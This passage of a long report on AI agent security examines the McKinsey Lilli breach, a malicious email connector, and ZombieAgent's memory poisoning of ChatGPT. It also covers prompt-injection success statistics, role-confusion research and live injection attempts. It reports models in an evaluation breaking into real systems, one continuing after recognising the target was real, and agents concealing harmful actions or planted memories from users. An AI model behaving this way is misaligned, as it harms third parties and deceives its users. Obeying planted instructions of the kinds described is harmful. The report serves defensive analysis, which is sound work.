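The test took two hours and cost $20 in model usage, according to The Stack. The $20 presumably doesn't include the cost of building the agent. Most of the figures for what it reached come from CodeWall alone:

| Data | Amount CodeWall says was reachable | What CodeWall says the agent retrieved or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 46.5 million | No count of messages read |
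| Files | 728,000 | File names, but no count of files opened |
| User accounts | 57,000 | At least one employee identifier |
| Search histories | No total | Histories of individual employees |
| Passages from internal documents | 3.68 million | No count of passages read |
| Model configurations, including system prompts | 95 | No changes reported |

McKinsey confirmed the flaw but none of these figures. It said its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party had accessed "client data or client confidential information". That statement doesn't cover data about McKinsey's own staff. Such an investigation also depends on what the database had logged.

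The two sides disagree most clearly about the files. CodeWall lists 728,000 files, including 192,000 PDFs and 93,000 spreadsheets, and says anyone who knew where to look could download them. According to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, a person close to McKinsey said the files were stored separately and "never at risk". The safest reading is that the agent could see the file names. Names alone can be damaging if they include a client and a planned acquisition.

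Kiledjian thinks the flaw was real but objects that CodeWall does not clearly distinguish between data an attacker could have reached, data the agent read and data it copied out. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, and its totals may only be counts of database rows. He also doubts that the agent could have gained full control in two hours, because this kind of injection usually extracts data slowly.

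Counting rows would explain both the large totals and the short time. A query can count 46.5 million messages in a table without returning any of them. McKinsey could therefore be right that nobody read client data, even though an attacker could have done so, as CodeWall said. The public evidence supports the claims that the flaw was serious and that some live data was retrieved, but not that 46.5 million messages were stolen.

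CodeWall had a commercial reason to make the test sound dramatic, because it sells automated security testing and was looking for its first customers. But Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended the article before publication. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to the figures, though it may not have agreed with them.

It is also unclear whether CodeWall had permission for all of this. Price argues that McKinsey's public policy on reporting flaws counted as authorisation. Kiledjian replies that such a policy doesn't automatically allow someone to explore a live database, and that nobody has confirmed whether McKinsey's policy covered Lilli.

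### Why writable system prompts matter

Lilli's system prompts were in the same database as the chats. They set out how Lilli should answer questions, cite sources and decide what to refuse. CodeWall says the injection allowed the agent to write to the database as well as read it, so an attacker could have changed these instructions with one command.

An intruder could add a line telling Lilli to play down the risks of one software supplier. A consultant advising a hospital might then ask Lilli to compare suppliers and get a well-written answer with genuine sources that left out the supplier's history of security failures. She would have little reason to doubt it because it came from her firm's own system. Thousands of her colleagues could get similarly slanted answers, and some would reach clients. The intruder could also remove rules that stop Lilli from revealing internal data, or tell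 it to include confidential details in text that staff might send outside the firm.

An attacker who could change a system prompt would have much more power than EchoLeak gave, because the change would affect every conversation that used the prompt. The attacker's text would not have to get past a classifier or turn up in a search. Training models to follow the operator's instructions over those in emails or documents would not help, because the attacker's text would be in the operator's instructions.

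Such a change could also be hard to notice. Firms usually review code changes before releasing them, but editing a prompt in a database needs no release. As Kiledjian points out, the edit can still leave a trace if the firm records changes to its database and keeps earlier versions of its settings, so CodeWall's claim that a changed prompt leaves no trace in any log is too strong.

CodeWall did not report changing a prompt. Avoiding that on a live system was right, but it leaves the claim that the prompts could be changed unproven. The vulnerable endpoint saved searches, so its database account must have been able to write something. The account could change the prompts only if its permissions allowed it, and CodeWall has not published those permissions.

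A firm can protect its prompts by storing them with its program code, where a second person must approve each change, and by giving the web application read-only access to them. It can also sign each approved prompt with a cryptographic key kept outside the database, and have the software refuse any prompt whose signature doesn't match. These steps would slow down changes to prompts, but the delay is worth accepting for a platform that advises tens of thousands of people.

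### Stored chats as a target

The chats may have been the most valuable data in Lilli's database. CodeWall says they were in plain text, and that staff used Lilli to discuss strategy, finances, mergers and client work. CodeWall's total of 46.5 million messages is plausible. At half a million prompts a month, Lilli would have accumulated tens of millions of messages in two and a half years if answers were counted as well as prompts.

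Chat logs combine information that a firm otherwise keeps apart. A consultant might paste part of a contract from one restricted folder into a chat, then add salary figures from another. The log then contains both, without the access rules that protected the originals. A chat database holds everyone's conversations for as long as the firm keeps them, while EchoLeak could expose only what was in one employee's current context.

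Employees' questions can be revealing even without any documents. If a consultant asks ten questions in a week about the debts and pension costs of one company, someone who read them could guess that a client wants to buy it, and trade shares on that guess before the deal became public.

Firms often keep these records for reasons that have little to do with the employee's task. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes a basic configuration mistake that caused another exposure, and notes that logging every interaction for training or quality purposes made the exposure worse. At McKinsey, CodeWall found records of 1.1 million files and 217,000 agent messages passing through outside AI services, so deleting a chat from Lilli might not have deleted every copy.

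Deleting old chats is the most reliable protection, because an attacker can't steal what the firm no longer has. But some regulated firms must keep records of business communications, and investigators would need old chats to tell which answers a tampered prompt had affected. Such firms could move older chats to a separate archive that the AI platform can't read.

Encryption doesn't stop an injected command from reading messages if the database decrypts them automatically for any query. The application can instead encrypt each message before storing it and keep the key elsewhere, so that the command returns only scrambled text, but the database can then no longer search the messages easily.

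### When attackers use agents too

CodeWall's agent found in two hours a flaw that other testers had missed for more than two years. We can't infer from this how often such agents succeed, because CodeWall has not said how many other targets its agent failed to break into. The agent's choice of target was less independent than CodeWall implied in its article. Price told The Stack that he had asked a model for well-known organisations with public policies on reporting flaws, and it suggested McKinsey.

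Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is better evidence, because the company was reporting its own mistakes. Anthropic had set its Claude models exercises in breaking into a fictional company's systems. It told them they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that supplied the test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations.

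In one case, a model that couldn't reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 other targets on the internet. It used SQL injection and login details from an exposed debugging page to break into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real. In another, an older model obtained credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of a company's live data. It continued after recognising that the company was real.

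None of these attacks needed a sophisticated flaw, and the two victims that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed them. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

The models in the first three incidents ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks, but determined attackers have got around such safeguards before. In its 2025 campaign, a Chinese state-sponsored group told Claude that it was doing authorised security tests and split the work into harmless-looking pieces. Claude then did 80% to 90% of the operational work, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 criminals were using Claude Code in attacks that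 lasted several weeks.

Anthropic was itself the target in October 2026. Cathedral, a security startup, said its agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours through business software from other suppliers. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed that they had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said they had not reached its source code, its models or customers' conversations with Claude.

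The 12-hour figure makes the attack sound easier than it was. Anthropic says Cathedral first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software (凤凰网, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统*, 2026). Anthropic's monitoring also flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. Neither company has named the suppliers or the flaws, so outsiders can't judge how hard the flaws were to find.

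Cheap, persistent agents make it riskier to rely on a flaw staying obscure. Few human attackers would spend days testing the field names on every endpoint of an internal chatbot, but an agent can do this for many companies at once. Defenders can use the same method, with the advantage that they can give their agent the source code. McKinsey could have tested Lilli this way before launch and after each major change.

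Finding flaws sooner helps only if firms also fix them quickly. McKinsey closed Lilli's open endpoints within about a day of CodeWall's report, but the median time to fix known exploited flaws in Verizon's data was 43 days. An attacker's agent that needs only hours to find a way in could spend most of those 43 days searching the firm's data.

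## Malicious connectors and poisoned memory

An outsider would have had to break into McKinsey's database to edit Lilli's system prompts and influence every later conversation. Connectors and agent memory can give an attacker similarly lasting influence with less effort. A firm installs a connector once, and its agent may then use it hundreds of times a day. Text saved in memory can outlast the email or file it came from.

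### An email connector that copied every message

Businesses use Postmark to send automated email such as receipts and password resets. In September 2025, npm, a public registry of JavaScript software, hosted a package named postmark-mcp that let AI agents send email through Postmark. The security firm Koi discovered that the package secretly sent a copy of every email to the package's author, and called it the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

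In its *Security Alert*, Postmark denies any involvement and says it had not published its own connector on npm before the incident, which left the name free. According to Koi, the malicious connector's author copied the code of Postmark's genuine connector from GitHub, published it under the same name and used a real identity with a history of legitimate projects.

The first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put a hidden (BCC) recipient on each email. If the bank's support agent had used this version, the author would have received its reply about the overdraft fee and every other message it sent.

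Koi's estimate that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day went to the package's author is a guess based on 1,500 downloads a week and assumptions about how many copies were in use and how much email each one sent. Koi warns that such theft can continue for months, but this case was much shorter. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September and counts just over 1,643 downloads in total. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, followed on 26 September. If Koi's weekly figure is right, nearly all the downloads happened within about a week, so the harmless versions had little time to build a reputation.

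The author didn't answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. This prevented new installations, but installed copies kept sending email to the author until users removed them. Updating would not have helped, since ReversingLabs also classes the later version 1.0.18 as malware on its *postmark-mcp* page. Postmark advised users to uninstall the package, check their email logs and consider changing any credentials they had sent by email.

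Others have since tried the same kind of impersonation. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) and *MAL-2026-5485* describe packages that imitated the official connectors for two databases, Postgres and Supabase. The packages sent the computer's name and a few similar details to an outside server as soon as someone installed them. They took little data, and may have been a test of how many people would be fooled by the names.

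### What the agent can and cannot see

When an agent sends an email, the model writes the recipient, subject and text, and the connector's code sends the message. Postmark-mcp added its hidden recipient after the model had written these fields. The model then received an accurate confirmation that the email had been sent. Better training against prompt injection would not have stopped the attack, because it contained no instructions for the model and the connector's code never entered the model's context.

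An ordinary program using the same package would have leaked email in the same way. Plenty of ordinary software also sends email unattended, which weakens Koi's argument that agents make the problem worse because they use a tool repeatedly without anyone reviewing each use. Koi argues more convincingly that developers install connectors on their own initiative, so the connectors never appear in the firm's list of software or go through its supplier checks.

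A connector can also influence the model openly, through its tool descriptions. The connector's author writes these descriptions, and the agent's software puts them in the model's context so that the model can choose a tool. Suppose the bank has installed two connectors that can send email. If one connector's author describes its tool as the official one, required for all customer messages, the model will probably choose that tool more often, even if the description is false.

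An attacker can also use a misleading tool description to collect data. The developer of a currency converter could list the customer's name and account number as required inputs, and the model might supply them in what looks like a normal request. The developer could also use the converter's description to instruct the model to add a particular address whenever it uses the email tool. This could work even if the model never calls the converter and the email connector is genuine.

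Lahjouji and Colaco note that agents' tools increasingly come as third-party packages bundled with their own instructions. A firm that reviews only a connector's code could therefore miss an attack written in plain English in those instructions.

### Vetting, pinning and isolating connectors

A firm could keep its own registry of approved connectors and block all others. This would have stopped postmark-mcp if the reviewer had asked Postmark whether the package was genuine. Reviewing the code alone would not have been enough, since any of the first 15 versions would have passed. Employees would have fewer tools to choose from and, as with approvals of new applications, might bypass the process if it is slow.

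Pinning means fixing the exact version of a package so that it can't update itself. A firm that had pinned version 1.0.15 would not have received the extra line, though a firm that first installed the package on 18 September could have pinned the malicious version. Pinning also delays security fixes, so someone has to review and approve updates promptly. Pinning doesn't work for connectors that run on a supplier's servers, because the supplier can change the code without the customer installing anything. For these, the agent's software can at least save a copy of the approved tool descriptions and stop using a tool if its description changes.

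Isolation means running each connector separately, with access only to the files, credentials and internet addresses it needs. This would have stopped the two database packages from contacting an unknown server, but it would not have stopped postmark-mcp, which sent its hidden copies through Postmark, the one service it had to reach. Isolation takes work to set up and can break connectors that legitimately share files.

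A narrower rule would have worked better. The bank could set its mail service to reject any hidden recipient outside the bank, whatever the connector requests. A support agent rarely needs to send hidden copies, so the rule would disrupt little legitimate work.

Firms that run downloaded models need to vet them too. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) trained an open model so that, whenever it could run commands, it stole a stored secret and then answered the user normally. The behaviour was in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so there was no injected text for a filter to catch.

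### ZombieAgent: a stored instruction in ChatGPT

ChatGPT has memory, which is on by default, and connectors to services such as Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, describes how Zvika Babo, a researcher at the security firm, combined the two to steal data from every conversation a user had.

OpenAI had anticipated part of this. Once ChatGPT had used a connector, it could not use memory in the same chat, so an email could not plant a memory. ChatGPT also would not open an attacker's web address that came from memory.

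Babo found ways around both restrictions. Text in a file that the user uploaded could still change ChatGPT's memory. The restriction on connectors worked in only one direction, so ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use a connector.

Suppose a hospital administrator uploads a supplier's document containing hidden instructions that make ChatGPT save two rules to memory. The first is to check for an email with a certain subject line whenever the user sends a message, and to follow the instructions in that email. The second is to save any sensitive information the user shares. In every later chat, ChatGPT reads these rules, opens the attacker's email through the Gmail connector and leaks the data before answering the administrator's question.

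The attacker put the web addresses in the email because ChatGPT would not open addresses from memory. ChatGPT also would not add anything to an address, so Babo included a ready-made address in the email for each letter and digit and had ChatGPT spell out the data one character at a time, much as Ayush Paul did with Claude. Numbered sets of addresses recorded the order of the characters.

Deleting the supplier's document would not have helped the administrator, because ChatGPT had already saved a copy of the rules. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman et al., 2026) compares this to the persistence stage of a conventional malware attack, in which the intruder makes sure they will keep their access.

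Deleting the attacker's email would have interrupted the theft, because the first rule depended on it. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* states that the attacker doesn't need to send another email, but this is true only while the original is still in the inbox. The attacker could also keep control of the agent from outside by sending a new email with the same subject line and different instructions. Meanwhile, the second rule would continue collecting sensitive information in memory.

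Babo reported the flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. Radware doesn't explain the fix. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from opening links in emails, except for some, such as those in a well-known public index. That would block the letter-by-letter theft, but neither account mentions a change to what an uploaded file can write to memory. Altered memory can do harm even without an outgoing link. In one test, Radware changed a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give misleading medical advice.

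Radware's attacks were demonstrations, but some companies already plant memories for commercial purposes. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* reports that Microsoft found more than 50 examples from 31 companies in a 60-day review.

### How often planted memories work

In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) tested planted memories in simulated office work. An AI assistant went through 60 sessions of tasks, such as paying invoices and sending usage reports, for 20 invented companies. Some documents it read contained planted items, for example a false bank account for a supplier. One to 40 sessions later, the user made a request that depended on the same detail. An attack succeeded if the assistant used the false detail or carried out a planted instruction.

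Each of six models faced 150 planted items under three conditions. The first had no defence. In the second, software labelled each memory with its source and whether it was trusted, and showed the label to the model. In the third, the software also blocked actions based on an untrusted memory until the user confirmed it.

| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
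| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Without a defence, the outcome depended mostly on what the model saved. Llama saved every planted item. The other five models saved 12% of the bluntly worded items, such as orders to ignore an earlier setting, but 53% of those that read like a normal business update. A sentence giving a supplier's new account number contains nothing suspicious, since a real supplier might send the same one.

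The low rates for some models are not very reassuring, because Motwani's planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the model. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a single malicious email, practising on a local copy of an agent. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, didn't tell the user and acted on the memory in a later session. When agents checked the inbox unattended, the emails succeeded in 87.5% of 56 cases with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Simple handwritten attacks never succeeded against either model.

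### What it costs to protect memory

Enforced labels gave the best protection in Motwani's test but moderately reduced what the assistant could do alone. With no attacker present, the share of requests that it completed correctly without involving the user fell from 89–100% to 86% for every model. Each genuine fact from an outside document required one exchange with the user, after which the software treated it as the user's own statement. This extra step is worthwhile for a supplier's bank details, since a careful firm would confirm a new account anyway.

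The defense could burden real users more and protect them less, because Motwani's simulated user always knew the right answer. A busy employee might check an account number against the email that contained the false one. Llama's 5% rate assumed a user who wrongly approved one in ten planted details. The rate rose to 15% when the user approved half of them.

Showing labels without enforcing them made some models less secure and the careful ones more annoying to use. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku completed only 70% to 75% of requests without asking the user a question. The software merged the user's answers with untrusted memories on the same subject and marked the result as untrusted, so the assistant later asked the same question again. Keeping trusted and untrusted memories separate solved this.

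Recording sources also allows clean-up after an attack. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that had contained a planted item. Without source records, 67% to 93% of the planted items that had been saved remained in memory. With source records, none did. But the records covered whole sessions, so a clean-up could also delete genuine facts the assistant had learned in the same session.

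Expiry is a cruder protection. When Motwani's software deleted untrusted memories after 20 sessions, three models that had never lacked a detail before lacked one in 1% to 4% of requests. Expiry does help against attacks that wait. In *Trojan Hippo*, Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in an email assistant's memory to leak what the user later wrote about subjects such as health or tax. After 100 harmless sessions, the attack still worked 80% to 100% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the type of memory. But expiry can't stop an attack that takes effect the next day, and an attacker can resend the email that planted the instructions.

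Piet and colleagues also tested stricter rules. When the assistant saved nothing from any session in which it had read email, the attack's success rate fell to 5% or less, but the assistant forgot everything it had learned in those sessions. The bank's support agent reads email all day, so this rule would effectively switch off its memory. The bank might accept that, because staff can keep notes on each customer in its ordinary records system. Saving only the user's own messages was almost as effective at stopping the attack, but the assistant could no longer reliably recall its own earlier answers.

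Filters that look for suspicious content are a poorer choice. A detector that Zhang and colleagues tested missed 92% of their emails. Plain false statements may be even harder to catch, since they contain no commands. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), such statements made up 1.2% of the stored text but cut an agent's accuracy on a memory test from 85% to 30%.

Filters can also withhold good memories. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four defences on harmless conversations and found no measurable loss of accuracy, with at most 4.5% more text for the model to process. But one filter withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions, and an audit found no good reason for 48 of 50 sampled removals. A check on each memory's source appeared to have no downside, but only because every message in the test counted as coming from the user, so the check never acted.

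People can also review memories, though few will read weeks of saved notes. A false memory is easier to catch when the agent saves it. Zhang and colleagues added a sentence to the user's request asking the agent to list what it had checked and done. With GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, a personal agent program, the attack's full success rate fell from 75% to 1.8%. The agent still saved the false memory in 68% of cases, so the user would have had to notice it in the reply and delete it.

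Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in a different program, still concealed the attack in a quarter of cases despite the same request. The software that writes to memory should therefore send the notice, because it can report every change whatever the model's reply contains. To avoid flooding employees, a firm could limit notices to memories from outside sources that affect payments, recipients or access rights.

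## How often injected instructions succeed, and whether criminals use them

In the tests of poisoned memory, a few researchers attacked agents they had set up themselves. A public competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, provides broader evidence of how often planted instructions succeed. The security firm Gray Swan ran it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and the British and US governments' AI institutes, and published the results in March 2026.

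### 271,588 attempts on 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people attacked AI agents for $40,000 in prizes. Of their 271,588 attempts on 13 models, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. The 41 scenarios involved agents that use business tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

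In each scenario, a user gave the agent an ordinary task, and the attacker could write one piece of text that the agent would read while doing it. In one scenario, the user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controlled a marketing email in the inbox and had to get the assistant to mark a warning about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss the deadline.

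To count as a success, an attack also had to stay hidden. In most scenarios, software first checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an automated judge then checked that the agent's final answer gave no sign of it. This rule is sensible because few users read anything but the final answer, but it makes the published success rates lower than the rates at which agents did harm. If an agent sends money to a thief, the firm loses the money even if the agent mentions the payment afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those cases, so attacks on it succeeded 8.5% of the time. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, 0.5%, partly because it hid the harmful action in only 24% of the cases where it took one.

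Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in every scenario that counted towards the results, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37. A model's general ability was a poor guide to its security. Kimi K2 scored about the same as Gemini on a difficult science test, but attacks on it succeeded 4.8% of the time. Agents that used business tools, like the bank's support agent, were the easiest to attack, with 4.8% of attempts succeeding, compared with 2.5% for coding agents.

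Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could read the whole conversation in advance and knew which action to trigger. A stranger writing to a bank would have to guess both. However, a real attacker can send a second email after seeing the reply to the first, which the competition did not allow. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were among the co-authors, but participants did not know which model they were attacking, so they could not favor a sponsor's model.

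The organisers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who practises on a weak model that anyone can download therefore learns little about how to beat the strongest ones. But an attack that beats the strongest model will probably beat a cheaper one too, which matters to firms that choose the cheaper one to save money. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

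### Newer models, and figures that don't compare

The competition's models are now old. Anthropic, Gray Swan and the two government institutes have since built a benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to the Japanese news site TechFeed. A single attempt succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic tested in summer 2026. With 15 attempts, the rates rose to 5.5% and 2.0%.

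Anthropic's autumn models appear to do at least as well. Anthropic calls Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on that benchmark in the model's system card, the test report a developer publishes at release. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test.

The card also describes a weakness, which Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains. Opus 5.5 resists instructions in web pages and tool outputs better than earlier models, but is more likely to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste in. An insurer whose claims handlers paste customers' letters into the chat could therefore be worse off after upgrading. It could avoid this by having staff attach the letter or let the agent fetch it.

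It is tempting to line up all these percentages and read off a trend. The published figures for three Claude models show why this doesn't work:

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Public competition, all attempts | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks, one attempt | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | Newer benchmark, one attempt | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, attacker that adapts, one attempt | 7.03% |
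| Opus 4.8 | The same with Anthropic's safeguards | 2.09% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser, before safeguards | about 31% |
| Opus 5 | Newer benchmark, one attempt | 0.2% |
| Opus 5 | Browser, in Anthropic's own software | 0% |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the 4.7% figure, and VentureBeat reports the coding and browser figures for Opus 4.8. The rate for Opus 4.8 varies about sixtyfold, depending on the test. The competition counted every attempt, including participants' clumsy first ones, whereas a benchmark uses attacks that testers have already selected. A fixed list of attacks is also easier to resist than an attacker who changes the text after each failure. Tests also differ in whether they include the safeguards around the model and whether they require the attack to stay hidden.

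The zero for Opus 5 comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and covers 129 scenarios. It is a very good result, but it doesn't mean the risk is zero. If attackers could break 2% of all such scenarios, a test of 129 would still show no successful attacks about 7% of the time. A firm choosing a model should compare rates only within one test, preferably one that resembles its own use. The coding figures are of little use for judging a support agent that reads email.

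### What repetition does to a low rate

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one tells us nothing about the next. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At a success rate of 1% per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.1%, that chance is 9.5%, and the attacker would need 693 attempts for an even chance. If the success rate falls to a tenth, the attacker therefore needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That is an obstacle if each attempt takes work or might alert someone, but not if the attacker can send 700 emails in a minute to a mailbox that nobody watches.

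Real attempts are rarely independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. Gray Swan's testers succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Based on the one-attempt rate, the formula for independent attempts predicts 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The gap at 100 attempts is large, probably because some scenarios are much harder than others. For example, if 10% of attempts succeeded in one scenario out of ten and none succeeded in the other nine, the average success rate would be 1%. The formula would then predict that 100 attempts on each scenario would succeed in 63% of scenarios, but the attacker would succeed only in the weak one, which is 10% of them.

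Sending the same text again also raises the chance of success by less than the formula predicts, because a model that ignored it once will probably ignore it again. Repetition can mislead testers too. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times, and describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

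In the competition, attacks that had beaten a Claude or GPT model worked at least half the time when the organisers ran them on the same model again. The 0.5% success rate for Opus 4.5 therefore mostly reflects how hard it was to find a working attack. An attacker who already has one, or buys one, has odds closer to 50%. Attackers can also search for one using their own account with the same model, so the victim may never see the failed attempts.

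Many firms also use the same few models. If 1,000 banks each faced an independent 0.1% risk, about one would be compromised. If they all ran the same agent, one email with injected instructions could work against hundreds of them or against none. A regulator should worry much more about the shared agent, even if the average number of compromised banks is the same.

### Why models obey planted text

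David C argues from how models are built that nothing inside them enforces a line between instructions and data. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for that line in models' internal activity. The software around a model labels each piece of text with a role, such as system prompt, user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning, and this label is meant to determine how much authority the text has. Ye and colleagues found that models infer who is speaking mainly from the style of the text.

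To measure this, they put passages of ordinary web text under each label in turn. They then trained a simple classifier, which they call a role probe, to identify the label from the numbers inside the model as it processed the text. Because the words were the same under every label, the probe could learn only the label's effect.

They applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning, compared with 83% without any labels. The probability was still 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as coming from the user, so the style of the text had overridden the label.

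Two further results link this confusion to successful attacks. Planted text that imitated the style of a model's own reasoning succeeded 61% of the time. When another model reworded the text to remove that style but keep the argument, the rate fell to 10%. Ye and colleagues also ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data and sorted them by how much confusion the probe measured. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the least confusion and 70% in the group with the most. The rewording experiment is the better evidence because it changed little besides the style, while the sorted attempts show only a correlation.

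This account is convincing for the models tested, but outsiders can't run the probes on closed models such as Claude, because the probes need access to a model's internal activations. The newest models may also track labels better. Low attack success rates on benchmarks can't settle whether they do, because a model can resist an attack either by recognising that the text came from a web page and has no authority, or by recognising the wording from its training. Only the first would protect it against a new attack.

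Opus 5.5's weakness with pasted text may come from relying more on labels that show where text came from. Pasted text arrives inside the user's message, so it is labelled as the user's even when a stranger wrote it. Relying more on labels would make a model safer with web pages but more likely to follow instructions in pasted letters, which is the pattern Anthropic reports. This explanation is only a guess, but if it is right, firms would still have to label text correctly even if models were better trained.

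### Seven stages of an attack

Getting a model to follow one planted instruction is usually only the start. Brodt and colleagues divide a full attack into seven stages and call the planted text "promptware", because they think it now behaves like malware. Their study covers 36 incidents and demonstrations between February 2023 and January 2026. Of these, 21 date from 2025 or later, and six of the 21 involved enterprise tools, including EchoLeak. A count of the entries in their main table shows how often each stage occurred:

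| Stage | What the attacker achieves | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The planted text gets into the model's context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something its rules forbid | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The planted text has the model find out what it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The instructions survive into later sessions | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker can send new instructions | 2 |
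| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or programs | 11 |
| Action on objective | The attacker steals data, runs code or does other harm | 36 |

By the same count, 22 cases reached four or more stages, though Brodt and colleagues give "at least twenty-one" in their abstract and fifteen in their introduction. No case reached more than five. Among the six enterprise cases, ZombieAgent and Reprompt reached five stages, three others reached four, and an attack on Notion AI reached three.

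A firm can plan its defenses by asking what would stop an attack at each stage. For example, a bank that can't keep planted text out of its agent's context can still stop the agent from saving it to memory. But counting the stages overstates how elaborate some attacks were. Brodt and colleagues count EchoLeak as persistent because the email stayed in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it, but any email stays in a mailbox until it is deleted.

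They also find that attacks have grown longer, from two or three stages in 2023 to as many as five. Nearly all of the 36 cases were researchers' demonstrations, so the increase mostly reflects what they chose to show and doesn't show that criminals became more skilled. Researchers also had more to attack as agents gained memory and connectors. The clearest exception is Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet and lost $47,000 in November 2024. But Freysa was a public game in which people paid to try to persuade the agent to release its money, and the winner did so by writing to it directly.

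### What attackers have done outside the laboratory

People plant instructions for AI agents on live websites. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, identifies 22 techniques for hiding or wording these instructions. In December 2025, the team found a scam page selling "military glasses" that contained hidden instructions for AI ad-review systems to approve it. Instructions on other pages were meant to make agents pay money, delete data or reveal sensitive information.

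Unit 42 concludes that attackers are now actively using injected instructions as a weapon. This is true of attempts, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which the instructions had fooled a working AI ad reviewer. It also graded attacks by the attacker's intent rather than the outcome, so a page telling agents to empty their users' accounts counts as severe even if no agent has ever obeyed it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 Zscaler found live sites with hidden text meant to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments, but this doesn't show that any money was stolen.

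Some of the best-documented real uses of injected instructions had aims other than taking over an agent. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a hacking group that put a prompt about nuclear weapons in its malicious code, apparently so that a defender's AI model would refuse to continue examining it. A hospital's security team that uses a model to examine suspicious files should treat a refusal as a reason to look more closely.

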